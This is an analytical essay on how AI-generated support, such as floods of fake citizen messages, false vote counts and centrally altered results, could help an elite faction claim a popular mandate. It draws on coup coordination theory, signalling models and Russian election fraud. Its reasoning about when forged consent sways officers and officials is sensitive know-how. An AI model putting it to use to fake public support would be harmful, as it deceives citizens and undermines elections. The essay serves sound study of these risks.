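# AI-Manufactured Consent and Popular Mandates in Contests Between Elites

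## What does a popular mandate give a faction?

Groups within a ruling elite have often fought one another by claiming popular support. AI-manufactured consent means using artificial intelligence to produce that support, or the appearance of it. A group might run an election it cannot lose, invent citizens who seem to support it, or persuade real citizens through individual conversations. Whether any of this would help depends on what popular support does for a group that has it.

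On 12 June 1991 Boris Yeltsin won the presidency of the Russian republic, then still part of the Soviet Union, with 58.6 percent of the vote in a contested election. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, had never won such a vote. A congress of deputies had chosen him in March 1990, with no other candidate, although the constitution called for a direct election. In August 1991 a committee of senior Soviet officials confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. Yeltsin refused to recognize the committee, and supporters gathered around the Russian parliament building in Moscow to protect him. The coup collapsed within days. Gorbachev returned to Moscow, but much of his power had passed to Yeltsin and the leaders of the other republics.

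Yeltsin had won 45.5 million votes before he faced the coup, but he also had an office, a staff and a crowd outside, and his opponents hesitated. Judging whether a fake mandate could have had the same effect requires working out what the real one contributed to the coup's defeat.

A popular mandate is a claim to rule or act based on the support the population has shown for the claimant. A faction is a group within the elite that competes with other groups for control of the state. Yeltsin's circle and the emergency committee were both factions, since the leading men on each side had risen through the Communist Party.

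Factions in authoritarian regimes often disagree about whether they need a mandate. The political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter described this split in 1986, in a passage quoted in *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart, 2015). Hardliners think that authoritarian rule can and should continue. Softliners may have been just as ready to use repression at the start, but they have come to believe that the regime will soon need some form of electoral legitimation, and that it must first grant certain freedoms, enough to satisfy parts of the opposition at home and opinion abroad. If a regime could get a mandate without granting those freedoms, the softliners would lose much of their argument for opening up.

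### Legitimacy in the eyes of other power-holders

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) defines legitimacy as the likelihood that other authorities will back up a ruler's decisions, a definition Tilly took from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. Legitimacy in this sense differs from a moral right to rule, which most people today would trace to the consent of the governed. It usually depends less on the ruler's subjects than on other people who hold power. A decree is legitimate to the extent that the treasury pays for it, the courts let it stand and the police enforce it. Tilly added that other authorities are much more likely to back a challenged ruler who controls substantial force, partly because they fear retaliation and partly because they want a stable environment.

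A leader or faction can easily be legitimate in one of these senses and not the other. Gorbachev had the same legal right to rule on 20 August 1991 as a week earlier, but several of his most powerful officials had stopped acting on his decisions. A faction that wins by fraud has no moral right to rule, but if the generals, judges and governors go along with it, it is legitimate by Stinchcombe's definition. The moral question matters a great deal, but it does not determine whether a fraud would work.

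Tilly's history of European states gives one reason for a faction to care what the public thinks even when other power-holders decide the outcome. Before the French Revolution, every European government relied on local magnates to rule the countryside, and those magnates were potential rivals of the king and possible allies of a rebellious people. One member of the elite could therefore use popular anger against another. Kings spent generations pulling down the magnates' castles and breaking up their private armies, and by the later eighteenth century most European monarchs had professional forces far stronger than any other armed body in their territory. A modern faction rarely has an army of its own, so it seems that it must win over the state's, which makes anything that sways officers and officials more valuable.

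### Four uses of a mandate

The most familiar thing a popular mandate gives a faction is a recognized right to rule. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski argues that voting in a democracy authorizes compulsion. The winners may tax the losers, jail them and regulate their lives because they won the count, however good or bad their reasons are. That right also limits what rivals can say in public. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann notes that Thomas Jefferson called his election in 1800 a revolution, though no great policy changed. Lippmann judged Jefferson no readier than his rival Alexander Hamilton to hand government over to the unrefined will of the people. But Jefferson taught Americans to regard their constitution as democratic, although its framers had meant it to limit popular rule. A generation later Alexis de Tocqueville, a French visitor, noticed that even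 people who resented the republic would praise it in company.

A popular mandate has force only among people who accept popular votes as the source of authority, or who have to pretend that they do. Even among them, it may not have much force. Przeworski says he knows of no evidence that people obey election results because taking part makes them feel a duty to respect the outcome.

He thinks voting also secures obedience by forecasting who would win a fight. His argument starts with two parties tossing a coin to decide who governs. The winner gets a share x of what is at stake, where x is more than half, and the loser gets 1 − x. Each side also expects gains from future tosses, and their present value V depends on x and on e, the incumbent's chance of winning the next toss. The winner's total is then x + V(e, x) and the loser's is 1 − x + V(1 − e, x). Peace holds as long as each side's total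 is larger than what it would expect from violent conflict.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the prize is worth 100 per term, the winner takes 60, the coin is fair, and both sides value each term at 80 percent of the one before it. The loser gets 40 now and can expect an average of 50 in every later term, which is worth 240 altogether. A successful rebellion would bring the whole prize for good, worth 500, but fighting reduces the loser's payoff by 50 whatever the result. The loser should therefore rebel only if it puts its chance of victory above 58 percent.

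A vote could take the place of the coin. Przeworski calls voting "flexing muscles" because, if all men are equally strong and equally armed, the side with more votes would probably win a war. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet thought that societies had adopted majority rule for this reason, to give authority to the side that already had more force. In the example, a faction that had put its chances at 65 percent might see a landslide against it, lower its estimate to 50 percent and decide not to fight. A forged landslide could have the same effect if the faction believed it was real.

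But forging a mandate can weaken the loser's reason to obey. The loser of an honest contest obeys partly because it may win the next one. If it concludes that it will never be allowed to win, it can expect only 40 in every term. Obedience is then worth 200 instead of 240, and rebellion is the better choice at any chance of victory above 50 percent. So a faction known to rig its elections has to look stronger than one that wins them fairly, or leave its rivals a bigger share. Przeworski's model allows for incumbents who take less than they could so as not to provoke a revolt.

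Przeworski also gives the main objection to his own idea: once fighting becomes professional and technical, the number of voters on each side no longer indicates who would win. He argues that a vote can still reveal who would mutiny and against what, which dictatorships need secret police to find out. In August 1991, Yeltsin's voters had no tanks, so his election could at most suggest how soldiers might react to an order to fire on his supporters. That inference is less reliable than counting two armies. Any forecast of this kind persuades only if the evidence for it would be hard to produce were the claim false, which economists call a costly signal.

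A mandate can also give other people a point to coordinate on. The coin toss carries no information about strength or merit, but the parties can still be better off following it if each expects the other to do so. Przeworski quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who argued that constitutions are stable because it is hard to get people to re-coordinate on something else. A provincial governor on the first morning of a coup may have no strong view about who ought to rule, but he badly wants to end up on the side that the other governors join. A recent election result points them all to the same person. He can follow it without liking the winner or even trusting the count, as long as he thinks the others will follow it too. This depends on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. In principle a false result could serve this purpose as well as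 a true one, but it could fail very quickly once each governor realized that the others did not believe it either.

Lastly, a mandate can come with people who are able to act. Supporters can go on strike, fill a square or keep a ministry running after its staff have walked out, and some of them are soldiers who can refuse an order. A large vote is only evidence that many such people exist, though it is easy to confuse this benefit with the forecast. A tiny fraction of Yeltsin's voters came to the parliament building, and troops would have had to get past them. A faction that has evidence of support but lacks people who will act is weaker than it looks, unless AI takes over the work those people would do.

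### Manufactured consent

Writers on democracy have worried for a century that leaders produce the public opinion they claim to follow. Lippmann used the phrase "the manufacture of consent" in 1922. He considered it a very old art that democracy was supposed to end, but psychology and modern communications had greatly improved it. He observed that leaders often pretend to have discovered a program the public already had in mind, and that those who believe this are usually deceiving themselves.

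Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations business, made a profession of what Lippmann had described. In *Semantic Tyranny*, Jansen (2013) compares their books and shows that Bernays turned Lippmann's criticism into a defense of public relations, then claimed for decades that Lippmann had supplied the theory for it. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Bernays called such persuasion the very essence of the democratic process, but conceded that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully. He thought that only people whose actions deserve good will can keep it in the long run, but that others can keep it long enough to do a lot of damage.

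Short-lived manipulation can matter more to a faction than to most advertisers, because a struggle for power may be over in a week. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter granted that nobody can fool all the people all the time, but replied that history is a series of short-run situations, some of which change the course of events permanently. He argued that politics mostly runs on "a manufactured will", which organized groups create much as advertisers create demand, so the political process produces the will of the people rather than being driven by it. Voters usually can't test a political claim as a smoker can test a cigarette, so Schumpeter expected manipulation to work better in politics than in commerce, except on matters close to people's own lives and finances.

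Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took the title of their 1988 book, *Manufacturing Consent*, from Lippmann's phrase, but they described a process that needs no single manipulator. They argued that money and power filter the news through such things as concentrated ownership and dependence on advertising, which pushes dissent to the margins. In *The Propaganda Model*, Herman (2008) recalls that American media's regular reliance on elite sources prompted the theory. The theory explains how an elite as a whole might get its views across. It explains less about how one faction beats another, since the rivals may own newspapers too.

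All of these writers were thinking mainly of real people whose opinions someone had shaped. Contests between factions require a broader definition, so here manufactured consent means public support, apparent or actual, that a faction produces and then cites as a mandate. It can take three forms. In a false count, the organizers misreport how many people voted for them, signed a petition or came to a rally. False voices are messages, accounts or poll answers that seem to come from citizens but do not. Induced support comes from real people whom the faction has persuaded, perhaps by lying to them. A staged mandate is one that rests on a false count, false voices or greatly inflated numbers.

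Induced support is hard to judge because it would survive an honest recount, and its supporters can march and strike like anyone else. Schumpeter admitted that genuine and manufactured will are hard to tell apart, because even our settled wishes come partly from past influences, including propaganda. If persuasion alone spoiled a mandate, no politician would ever have had one. A more workable test is whether people could have refused. Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024), calls a regime democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove governments. *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* argues against Schumpeter that even if preferences are easy to manipulate, people may keep some control of government through constitutional limits and by contesting what it does. By that standard, a faction has a flawed mandate if it persuades voters with misleading messages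 while its opponents can answer and the count is honest. If it also silences its opponents, it fails the test because people could not have refused.

The three forms supply different things. A false count might provide a title and a name to coordinate on, and false voices could make a faction look popular before anyone has voted, but neither brings people into the street. Induced support can in principle serve all four uses, if the persuasion works and lasts long enough.

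What a mandate does for a faction also depends on the audience. A foreign ministry may want only a title it can cite in a statement, whereas a colonel has to guess whether his men will shoot, and a rival minister is watching what the other ministers do. A mandate binds an audience when its members obey or accommodate the holder because of it, even though they lose something by doing so. The test for any method of manufacturing consent is therefore which of the four uses it can supply, and to which audience.

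## When does a claim of mass support change what rivals do?

A rival may yield to a faction that claims a popular mandate because he believes that the faction is popular and that fighting it would go badly. He may also yield without believing the claim, because he expects everyone around him to yield. AI can weaken the first reason by making evidence of popularity nearly worthless, but the second can remain because people can still coordinate on an announcement that none of them believes.

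### What a million messages prove

Imagine a general who has to decide whether to back a faction, and who thinks it as likely as not that the faction is popular. Within a day, a million messages supporting it appear online. How far they should move him depends on how likely such a flood would be if the faction were popular, compared with how likely it would be if the faction were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts this in terms of odds:

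odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | popular) ÷ P(evidence | unpopular)

Suppose a popular faction would draw a million messages 80 percent of the time and an unpopular one 10 percent of the time. Seeing a million messages then multiplies the general's odds that the faction is popular by 8, from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89 percent. Now suppose AI can write the messages and run the accounts, so that a popular faction produces a million messages 90 percent of the time and an unpopular one 85 percent. The same evidence then multiplies his odds by only about 1.06, and his estimate rises from 50 percent to 51 percent.

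He can also learn from silence, and the same rule gives his estimate when no messages appear:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| His estimate if he sees the messages | 89% | 51% |
| His estimate if he sees none | 18% | 40% |
| His average estimate of a truly popular faction | 75% | 50% |
| His average estimate of a truly unpopular faction | 25% | 50% |

The averages weight the first two rows by how often each outcome happens. A popular faction drops from 75 to 50 percent in the general's eyes, although it has lost no supporters. An unpopular faction climbs from 25 to 50 percent without convincing him of anything. It may therefore want to flood the channel even if nobody takes the messages seriously, because doing so wipes out the evidence against it. The popular faction can't simply refuse to take part, because silence now counts slightly against it. To regain its advantage, it has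 to find proof of support that AI hasn't made easy to fake.

All this assumes that the general knows what AI can do. If he still reasons with the old figures, forged messages will raise his estimate to 89 percent. But if he thinks there is even a one-in-five chance that the faction has such tools, whether or not it is popular, his estimate reaches only 77 percent, and at an even chance it reaches 64. Forged messages persuade best while their audience underestimates the forgers. That period probably ends after a scandal or two, but it could last long enough for forgeries to decide a coup.

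The size of the flood matters less than it seems to, because messages that one operator could have produced amount to a single piece of evidence. If a million citizens had each decided independently to write, every message would multiply the odds a little further, and the total would be overwhelming. The general's initial estimate also matters. If he had first given the faction a 10 percent chance of being popular, the genuine-looking flood would have raised his estimate to 47 percent, while the flood from the age of AI would have left it between 10 and 11 percent.

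What the popular faction needs is a costly signal, and whether a display counts as one depends on three quantities. Let B be what a faction gains when others believe it is popular. Let c_P be what a certain display costs a popular faction, and c_U what the same display costs an unpopular one. The display tells the two apart when

c_P < B < c_U

Say that B is 10. Filling the capital's main square costs a popular faction 2, because people come on their own, and costs an unpopular faction 30 in buses, wages and threats. Only the popular faction will fill the square, so a full square is good evidence of popular support. If AI lets the unpopular faction fake an equally convincing display for 1, both factions will put one on, and rivals won't be able to tell from the display which faction is popular.

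The condition concerns the difference between the two costs. If the display cost both factions 9, it would show that the faction staging it had 9 to spend, which a rival may well want to know, but not that anyone supported that faction. A costly display can even reveal something the sender would rather hide. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) examines rulers who take costly steps to deter an attack before it starts, and notes that a heavy police presence may lead citizens to infer that their leader is afraid.

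### Obedience without belief

Suppose ten commanders receive an order from a faction that claims to be the government. None of them cares who is popular, and each will obey only if he expects at least six of the other nine to obey.

In this game, the only stable outcomes are that all ten commanders obey or that none does. If seven or more obey, each holdout sees at least seven colleagues obeying and joins them. If six or fewer obey, each commander who obeys sees at most five others obeying and stops. Which outcome occurs depends on what each commander expects the others to do, not on the commanders' weapons or opinions.

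The faction then falsely announces on state television that it has won 80 percent of the vote, and no commander believes it. Before the broadcast, each commander thought each of his nine colleagues had a 50 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that at least six obey is 25 percent, so he would hold back. If the broadcast raises the figure for each colleague to 70 percent, only because it is the one thing they have all just heard, that chance rises to 73 percent, so he obeys. The others reason in the same way, so all ten obey, although none of them believes the result.

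A claim of mass support can change what rivals do because it is public. Chwe (1998) argues in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems, and that mass ceremonies create power partly by supplying it. Postrel, in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, applies his idea to a presidential inauguration, where the content of the ceremony matters less than each viewer's knowledge that the others are watching. An experiment reported in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* tested the effect of publicity. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher profit, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or when each had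 learned the payoffs privately.

This counts against personalized persuasion as a way to coordinate an elite. A million private conversations, each adapted to its listener, might all be convincing but leave every listener unsure what the others had heard, so one dull broadcast would probably coordinate them better.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh has applied the same reasoning to coups. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he treats a coup as a coordination game, rather than as a battle that the stronger side would win or an election that the more popular side would win. The reviewer had once argued that Lesotho was unlikely to have another coup because its citizens overwhelmingly rejected military rule in surveys, but conceded after reading Singh that this was a mistake. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh advises plotters to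 use their airtime to insist that they have already won and that most of the important people have pledged support, rather than to argue that their cause is just. These claims may come true because the plotters made them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and the bluff is directed at high-ranking officers.

Those officers, though, need to believe that the rest of the army has changed sides. A popular mandate helps only if they take it as a sign of what other officers will do. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, goes further and models coups in which influence comes from arms, command and proximity, so adding more people to a plot contributes nothing. In the commanders' game too, ten million voters matter only because their support can be announced.

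Some people act without waiting to see what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that in one of Singh's own cases the plot failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, and that loyalty seems to have counted for more there than messaging. A few committed people can also decide the outcome of the commanders' game. If six will obey the faction whatever happens, the other four will follow. If three openly refuse, the remaining seven can still each count on six colleagues, and obedience may hold. If a fourth openly refuses, the remaining six have only five colleagues each, and they all stop obeying.

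If someone proved on live television that the result was forged, the effect would depend on what the commanders already thought about one another. If each commander privately disbelieved the result but thought the other nine believed it, the proof would remove his reason to expect them to obey, and obedience could collapse within an afternoon. If they all knew that none of them believed it, they would learn nothing new about the vote from the proof. They would then stop obeying only if they took the exposure as the moment to refuse, or if four of them refused where the others could see.

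Exposure does seem to work this way for crowds. Harvey and Mukherjee (2018), in *Methods of Election Manipulation and the Likelihood of Post-Election Protest*, summarize research by Susan Hyde and Nikolay Marinov, who found that citizens are more likely to overcome coordination problems and protest when credible monitors publicly condemn an election. Many of those citizens must have suspected fraud already, but the monitors gave them a reason to think others would act on the suspicion at the same time.

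### Shows of strength

Some rulers rig elections they would have won anyway, and barely hide it. Alberto Simpser, in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, explains this as a way to look strong. Blatant and excessive manipulation influences bureaucrats, politicians, unions and businesspeople as well as voters, and makes later challenges less likely. Because the cheating is visible, these people learn little from a landslide about how many voters like the ruler, but they learn a good deal about how many officials will break the law for him and get away with it.

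Gehlbach and Simpser (2015) formally modeled part of this argument in *Electoral Manipulation as Bureaucratic Control*. In their model, a bureaucrat works for a ruler only if he thinks the ruler is secure in power. Electoral manipulation can raise his estimate of that security enough that he works when he otherwise wouldn't. His work then makes the ruler more secure, so his higher estimate becomes partly correct.

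Under Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000, the Syrian regime spent scarce money on a leader cult that was transparently phony. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen asked why. In *Ambiguities after Asad* (2000), she answers that citizens didn't have to believe in the cult, only to act "as if" they revered their leader. The sillier the required praise, the better it proved that the regime could usually get most of them to obey. Her earlier article, *Acting "As If"* (1998), which draws on interviews with more than 100 Syrians, opens with a story about an army regiment. A visiting officer ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams. One after another, they described the leader's face lighting up the sky, or the leader crushing the sun in his hand. One soldier answered with an obscene insult and was beaten and discharged. Wedeen heard the story from a friend of the soldier, so some details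 may have changed in the retelling.

Every soldier in that line must have known that the others were making up their dreams. Wedeen observes that jokes and satirical films showed Syrians that their fellow citizens were pretending too, which made them feel less isolated. But she also thinks that a cult can become more powerful when people acknowledge to each other that their obedience is involuntary. The Syrians were then like commanders who obey even though they all know that nobody believes the result.

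Haifeng Huang found a similar pattern in China in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). College students with more exposure to the state's ideological and political education were no more satisfied with the system of government than other students, but they were more likely to think the regime was strong at maintaining social control and less willing to take part in dissent. This is a correlation, so other differences between the students could explain some of it. *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* (Huang and Cruz, 2022) suggests that propaganda may hold back dissent more through what people think it does to others than through its direct effect on their own views.

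Asad's displays of support worked even though they were obviously fake, because they used real people. Wedeen describes crowds holding up placards that together formed his face. Filling a stadium for such a display showed that the regime could make people attend who would rather have stayed at home. A generated video of the same scene requires only video software, so once the audience knows how easy it was to make, it is poor evidence of either strength or popularity. A faction could recover some of the effect by ordering governors and generals to praise the video in public, but then their obedience would be the signal, and the faction would need the power to compel it.

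Cross-country evidence supports this. Harvey and Mukherjee studied 277 elections in 108 countries between 1980 and 2004, using election monitors' reports to score three kinds of cheating from 0 to 3. Protest was more likely after administrative fraud, such as ballot stuffing and falsified counts. It had no significant link to intimidation, or to vote-buying and similar ways of mobilizing voters. The link between administrative fraud and protest was clearest where there was little vote-buying. Their explanation is that a few officials on the state payroll can falsify a count, while buying votes takes money and a large network of brokers who have to be watched. In one Taiwanese district, at least 45 percent of the voters who took the ruling party's money voted for someone else. A ruling party that can afford to buy votes despite such waste shows the opposition that it has money and a large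 organization.

These results don't establish that the signal deterred opponents. A party with thousands of brokers is stronger than one without them, and its opponents may have stayed at home because of the brokers themselves. Both explanations have the same implication for a faction that hopes to use AI. Forgery by a small team is one of the methods that require few resources, and it doesn't supply a network of brokers.

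Russia's 2011 parliamentary election fits poorly with the theory that regimes inflate election results to intimidate opponents. Ananyev and Poyker (2022), in *Do dictators signal strength with electoral fraud?*, compared where the election was manipulated with a regional opinion survey. If the regime had cheated to intimidate its opponents, they would have expected more cheating where it was less popular, but they found more where it was more popular. Larger margins of victory for the pro-regime party also failed to deter the mass protests that followed. This is only one election, and it tests the effect on protesters better than the effect on officials, whom Simpser also had in mind.

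Open cheating can also alienate the ruler's own supporters. Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) point out that many of the Russian regime's strongest supporters expect free and fair elections, which gives the regime good reason to hide its fraud. Fraud that impresses a provincial official may disgust a loyal voter, and a ruler can't easily show it only to the official.

### Rivals who already know the truth

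The general in the first example didn't know whether the faction was popular. Senior members of a regime usually have some idea, because they see police reports and private polls. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman built a theory of dictatorship on this difference in knowledge between insiders and everyone else.

*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models a ruler who is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite knows which he is, but the public has to judge from its living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to publish. If enough of the public decides that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him. The elite also wants to remove an incompetent ruler but is too small to do it alone. So the ruler buys the elite's silence or censors its messages, while telling the public that all is well. He can also pay for police. He funds all of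 this with money that would otherwise have raised living standards, and the public notices the loss. An incompetent ruler can survive this way as long as the economy doesn't suffer too large a shock.

Either bribery or censorship can emerge in the model, because members of the elite have to coordinate on whether to accept bribes. Where both are possible, the ruler is more likely to survive with bribery.

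Guriev and Treisman also apply the model to armed forces, where the informed are the top generals and ministers and the uninformed are the officers and ordinary soldiers. A general may know that a faction's million supporters don't exist, but he can't move against it without his colonels, who may know only what they see in the news. If the colonels believe in the million supporters, the general is almost as constrained as if he believed in them too. A faction trying to stop him would therefore aim its forgeries at the people he needs. It would also have to keep him from telling them what he knows, which would be difficult because a general has many ways of talking to colonels.

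In their account, propaganda is believable because it works as a costly signal. A competent ruler can demonstrate his competence for free, while an incompetent one has to spend money on faking the evidence and sometimes prefers to spend it on something else. A persuasive claim is therefore still somewhat more likely to be true. It seems to follow that if AI made faking almost free, incompetent rulers would always do it, and a rational public would ignore propaganda. The public would then give more weight to living standards and the elite's own messages, and the ruler would have to spend more on silencing the elite.

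Guriev and Treisman disagree with Simpser about why landslides intimidate. They think a large victory quiets the opposition because it reflects what voters really want, even though the ruler has manipulated their wants. A popular ruler can therefore prove his support by letting someone independent measure it, which an unpopular ruler can't safely do. Guriev and Treisman note that the Kremlin had let the independent Levada Center keep publishing polls about Vladimir Putin, which could confirm to Russians that he was broadly popular. Such good news may help rulers less than they hope. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) found that bad news about Putin's ratings lowered Russians' support for him, while good news had no effect. But an independent count is still hard for an unpopular faction to fake, while AI makes messages of support easy to fake. As forgery gets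 easier, refusing an independent count will make a faction look worse.

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) uses the Gallup World Poll as evidence that insiders and the public see different things. Highly educated people in democracies are more likely than others to approve of their government, but in many authoritarian states they are more critical of it and more aware that it censors the media. This fits the theory only loosely, because a graduate who dislikes his government doesn't necessarily know how many people support its rivals.

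They also show that dictators have become less openly violent. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62 percent of those who took power in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya used to boast that his opponents had been "executed on television". More recent autocrats tend to conceal their violence, as we would expect if they want the public to think well of them. Simpser's and Wedeen's theories may describe a different kind of regime, or the same regimes addressing a different audience.

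### Which assumptions matter

Much of the disagreement depends on what the audience is trying to find out. A colonel who wants to know whether crowds will defend a faction needs evidence of its popularity, and AI has made that evidence less reliable. If he wants to know whether the faction can punish him, he may learn a lot from an open fraud. *Authoritarian Elections* argues that a dictator's use of elections depends on what others already think of him. If they wrongly consider him weak but popular, he will hold an election to show his strength. If they rightly consider him strong but unpopular, he will hide the evidence of his unpopularity and use fraud to stay in office.

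It also matters whether the faction already controls the state. Simpser, Wedeen and Huang all describe people in power, who can order officials to falsify a count or students to sit through a class. A faction trying to take power usually can't do either on a national scale, so it can't prove its strength by making people pretend to support it. It has to persuade its rivals that it is popular, fool the people those rivals depend on, or become the faction that everyone expects everyone else to follow.

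These explanations are hard to tell apart because a rival who yields looks the same whichever one is true. The best test comes when someone publicly exposes a fraud and nothing else changes. Rivals who yielded because they believed the result should desert. Rivals who mistakenly thought everyone else believed it should also desert, and faster, because each will see the others leaving. Rivals who knew all along that nobody believed it may not desert.

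## Can AI help stage an election victory?

An unpopular faction can't safely let anyone independent measure its support, but it may be able to hold a managed election, in which the organizers control the candidates, the campaign, the turnout or the count enough to secure the result. Managing an election usually takes thousands of people, any of whom could refuse, talk to a journalist or do the job badly. AI would help a faction most if it made those people unnecessary.

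### Who has to cooperate

Russia's September 2026 election for the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, illustrates most of the stages. Organizers first control who can run, which requires election commissioners, prosecutors and judges. According to Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026), the election commission registered Yabloko, which had won 1.34 percent of the vote in 2021, presumably expecting it to stay marginal. Yabloko was the only party on the federal ballot that openly opposed the war in Ukraine. Its poll ratings and web traffic rose sharply, and on 10 August the Supreme Court removed its list of candidates from the ballot. The authorities also removed many individual challengers during the campaign, mainly through criminal cases and fines for "extremism".

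AI might have spotted the surge in Yabloko's web traffic a little sooner. Predicting the surge would have been harder, because opponents of the war had good reason to hide their views, a behavior political scientists call preference falsification. AI could also have drafted the ruling against the party, but a court still had to issue it and officials had to treat it as binding.

The campaign needs editors, broadcasters and censors. AI can probably replace more people at this stage than at any other, since it can both write propaganda and screen what others write. Turnout depends on employers who press their staff to vote. On the first morning of voting in 2026, Russia's online voting systems had to put voters in a virtual queue. Experts quoted by Russian Election Monitor attributed this to the many public employees whose bosses had told them to vote and report back by midday. AI could send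 such instructions and check the replies, but employees comply because a manager can punish them.

Counting paper ballots takes staff at every polling station, and Russia has more than 90,000 stations. Publishing the results takes only the people who enter them in a national database and put them online, and software could do nearly all of their work. Certifying the results takes even fewer people, perhaps a dozen commissioners, judges or legislators. Software cannot replace them, because other officials act on a certificate only if someone with the authority to sign it has signed it.

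### Agents who bet on the winner

Local staff are the hardest group to manage. *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud* (Rundlett and Svolik, 2016) starts from the observation that most fraud is the work of many local operatives rather than a central office. These operatives take a risk for the incumbent, who can reward them only if he stays in power.

In their model, which *Fraud-proofing Beyond Election Monitors* restates, each agent runs one precinct. He can see how popular the incumbent is there, but not in the country as a whole. By cheating he can add a fixed share of the vote, F, to the incumbent's local result. If the incumbent wins, this raises the agent's reward by wF. If the incumbent loses, the agent pays a penalty of cF. An agent who thinks the incumbent will win with probability p therefore cheats when

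p × w > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (c + w)

An agent's only clue to p is the incumbent's local support. If it is high, he infers that support is probably high elsewhere too. He also infers that other agents see the same thing and will cheat, which makes victory still more likely. The agents therefore tend to make the same choice.

Suppose each agent can add 20 percentage points, local support differs from national support by up to 10 points, and the reward is 3.62 times the penalty. An agent then cheats if he gives the incumbent at least a 22 percent chance, which in this example means whenever local support is above 29 percent. The results depend on the incumbent's true popularity:

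| True national support | Agents who cheat | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 25% | 32% | 31% |
| 33% | 72% | 47% |
| 35% | 82% | 51% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 55% | 100% | 75% |

With 33 percent support, the incumbent loses even though nearly three-quarters of his agents commit fraud for him. Every agent commits fraud when his support is 55 percent, although he would have won without it. He gets roughly the amount of fraud he needs only when his support is in a narrow range just above 34 percent.

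The model predicts more fraud where the incumbent is more popular, the reverse of what a planner short of votes would want. Rundlett and Svolik found preliminary support for this in precinct results from Russia's 2011 and 2012 elections. Ananyev and Poyker also found more manipulation where the regime was more popular, but their finding concerns the 2011 election, one of the same two.

Rundlett and Svolik miscalculated the reward that an incumbent should offer in their original article. Their formula let the share of cheating agents rise in a straight line with the incumbent's popularity, without keeping it between zero and 100 percent. Gieczewski, Rundlett and colleagues (2024) corrected the mistake in a corrigendum. The figures in the example above use the corrected reward.

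The correction does not change the model's two main thresholds (the local support at which an agent cheats and the national support at which the incumbent wins), the herding result, or the statistical analysis. Agents still cheat more when office is worth more to the incumbent, and less when the penalty for backing a loser is higher. But the original article implied that greater variation between precincts would increase fraud, whereas the corrected model implies that it would reduce fraud once victory is valuable enough. The corrected model also gives no simple answer about what happens when each agent can add more votes.

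There may have been too much fraud in the 2026 Duma election. Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026) reports that false votes for United Russia nearly pushed A Just Russia, a small nationalist party, out of parliament, so officials had to add votes for that party at the last minute. Shukshin infers in *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (2026) that the Kremlin wanted to prevent any change in the political landscape that it had not started itself. If so, enthusiastic local agents nearly caused such a change by adding too many votes for United Russia.

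### Would automation remove the need for popularity?

In the example, an incumbent who relies on agents wins if at least 34 percent of the country supports him. If he could alter every precinct's result himself, adding the same 20 points, he would win with 30 percent. Removing the agents' doubts therefore lowers the support he needs by only four points, partly because he was already paying them well. Central control would help him far more if it also let him add more than 20 points. There would then be no meaningful minimum of support in the model, though people might still not believe a result that differed too much from what they see around them.

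Central control would also let him choose the amount of fraud. He wouldn't have to explain a result of 75 percent when he had wanted 55, or fear that his agents would abandon him in a close race.

Centralized fraud would also weaken at least one proposed safeguard. *Fraud-proofing Beyond Election Monitors* suggests dividing a country into many similar districts and requiring the incumbent to win a large majority of them, each by a simple majority of votes. An agent who isn't sure that nearly all the other agents will succeed then has little reason to risk committing fraud. Someone who can alter the results in every district from one office doesn't depend on other agents, so this uncertainty wouldn't deter them.

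A faction would still need the people in that office, along with guards, engineers and the officials who certify the result. They face the same bet as the local agents. If they think the faction will lose, the promised reward is worth little and the penalty may be prison. Automation reduces the number of people who must expect the faction to win, but some still must. An incumbent can often persuade them that it will win because it controls the police. A faction trying to take power may have no evidence to offer them except its popularity, which it is trying to fake.

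Moscow has moved far toward counting votes without local agents. The city introduced online voting in 2019 in three of its 45 council districts, where the online results differed significantly from the in-person vote, according to JAMnews' *Falsifications and pressure*. In the Duma election of September 2021, opposition candidates in Moscow lost narrowly after officials added the online votes to the totals. Meduza's *Stop the steal rock the vote* (2021) reports that a city monitoring committee then audited the online vote, but the committee had already defended the election, and its audit had none of the legal force of a recount. Critics called the system a "black box". Online voters may in fact have been more favorable to the ruling party, especially if employers had pressed their staff to vote that way, but outsiders had no good way to find out.

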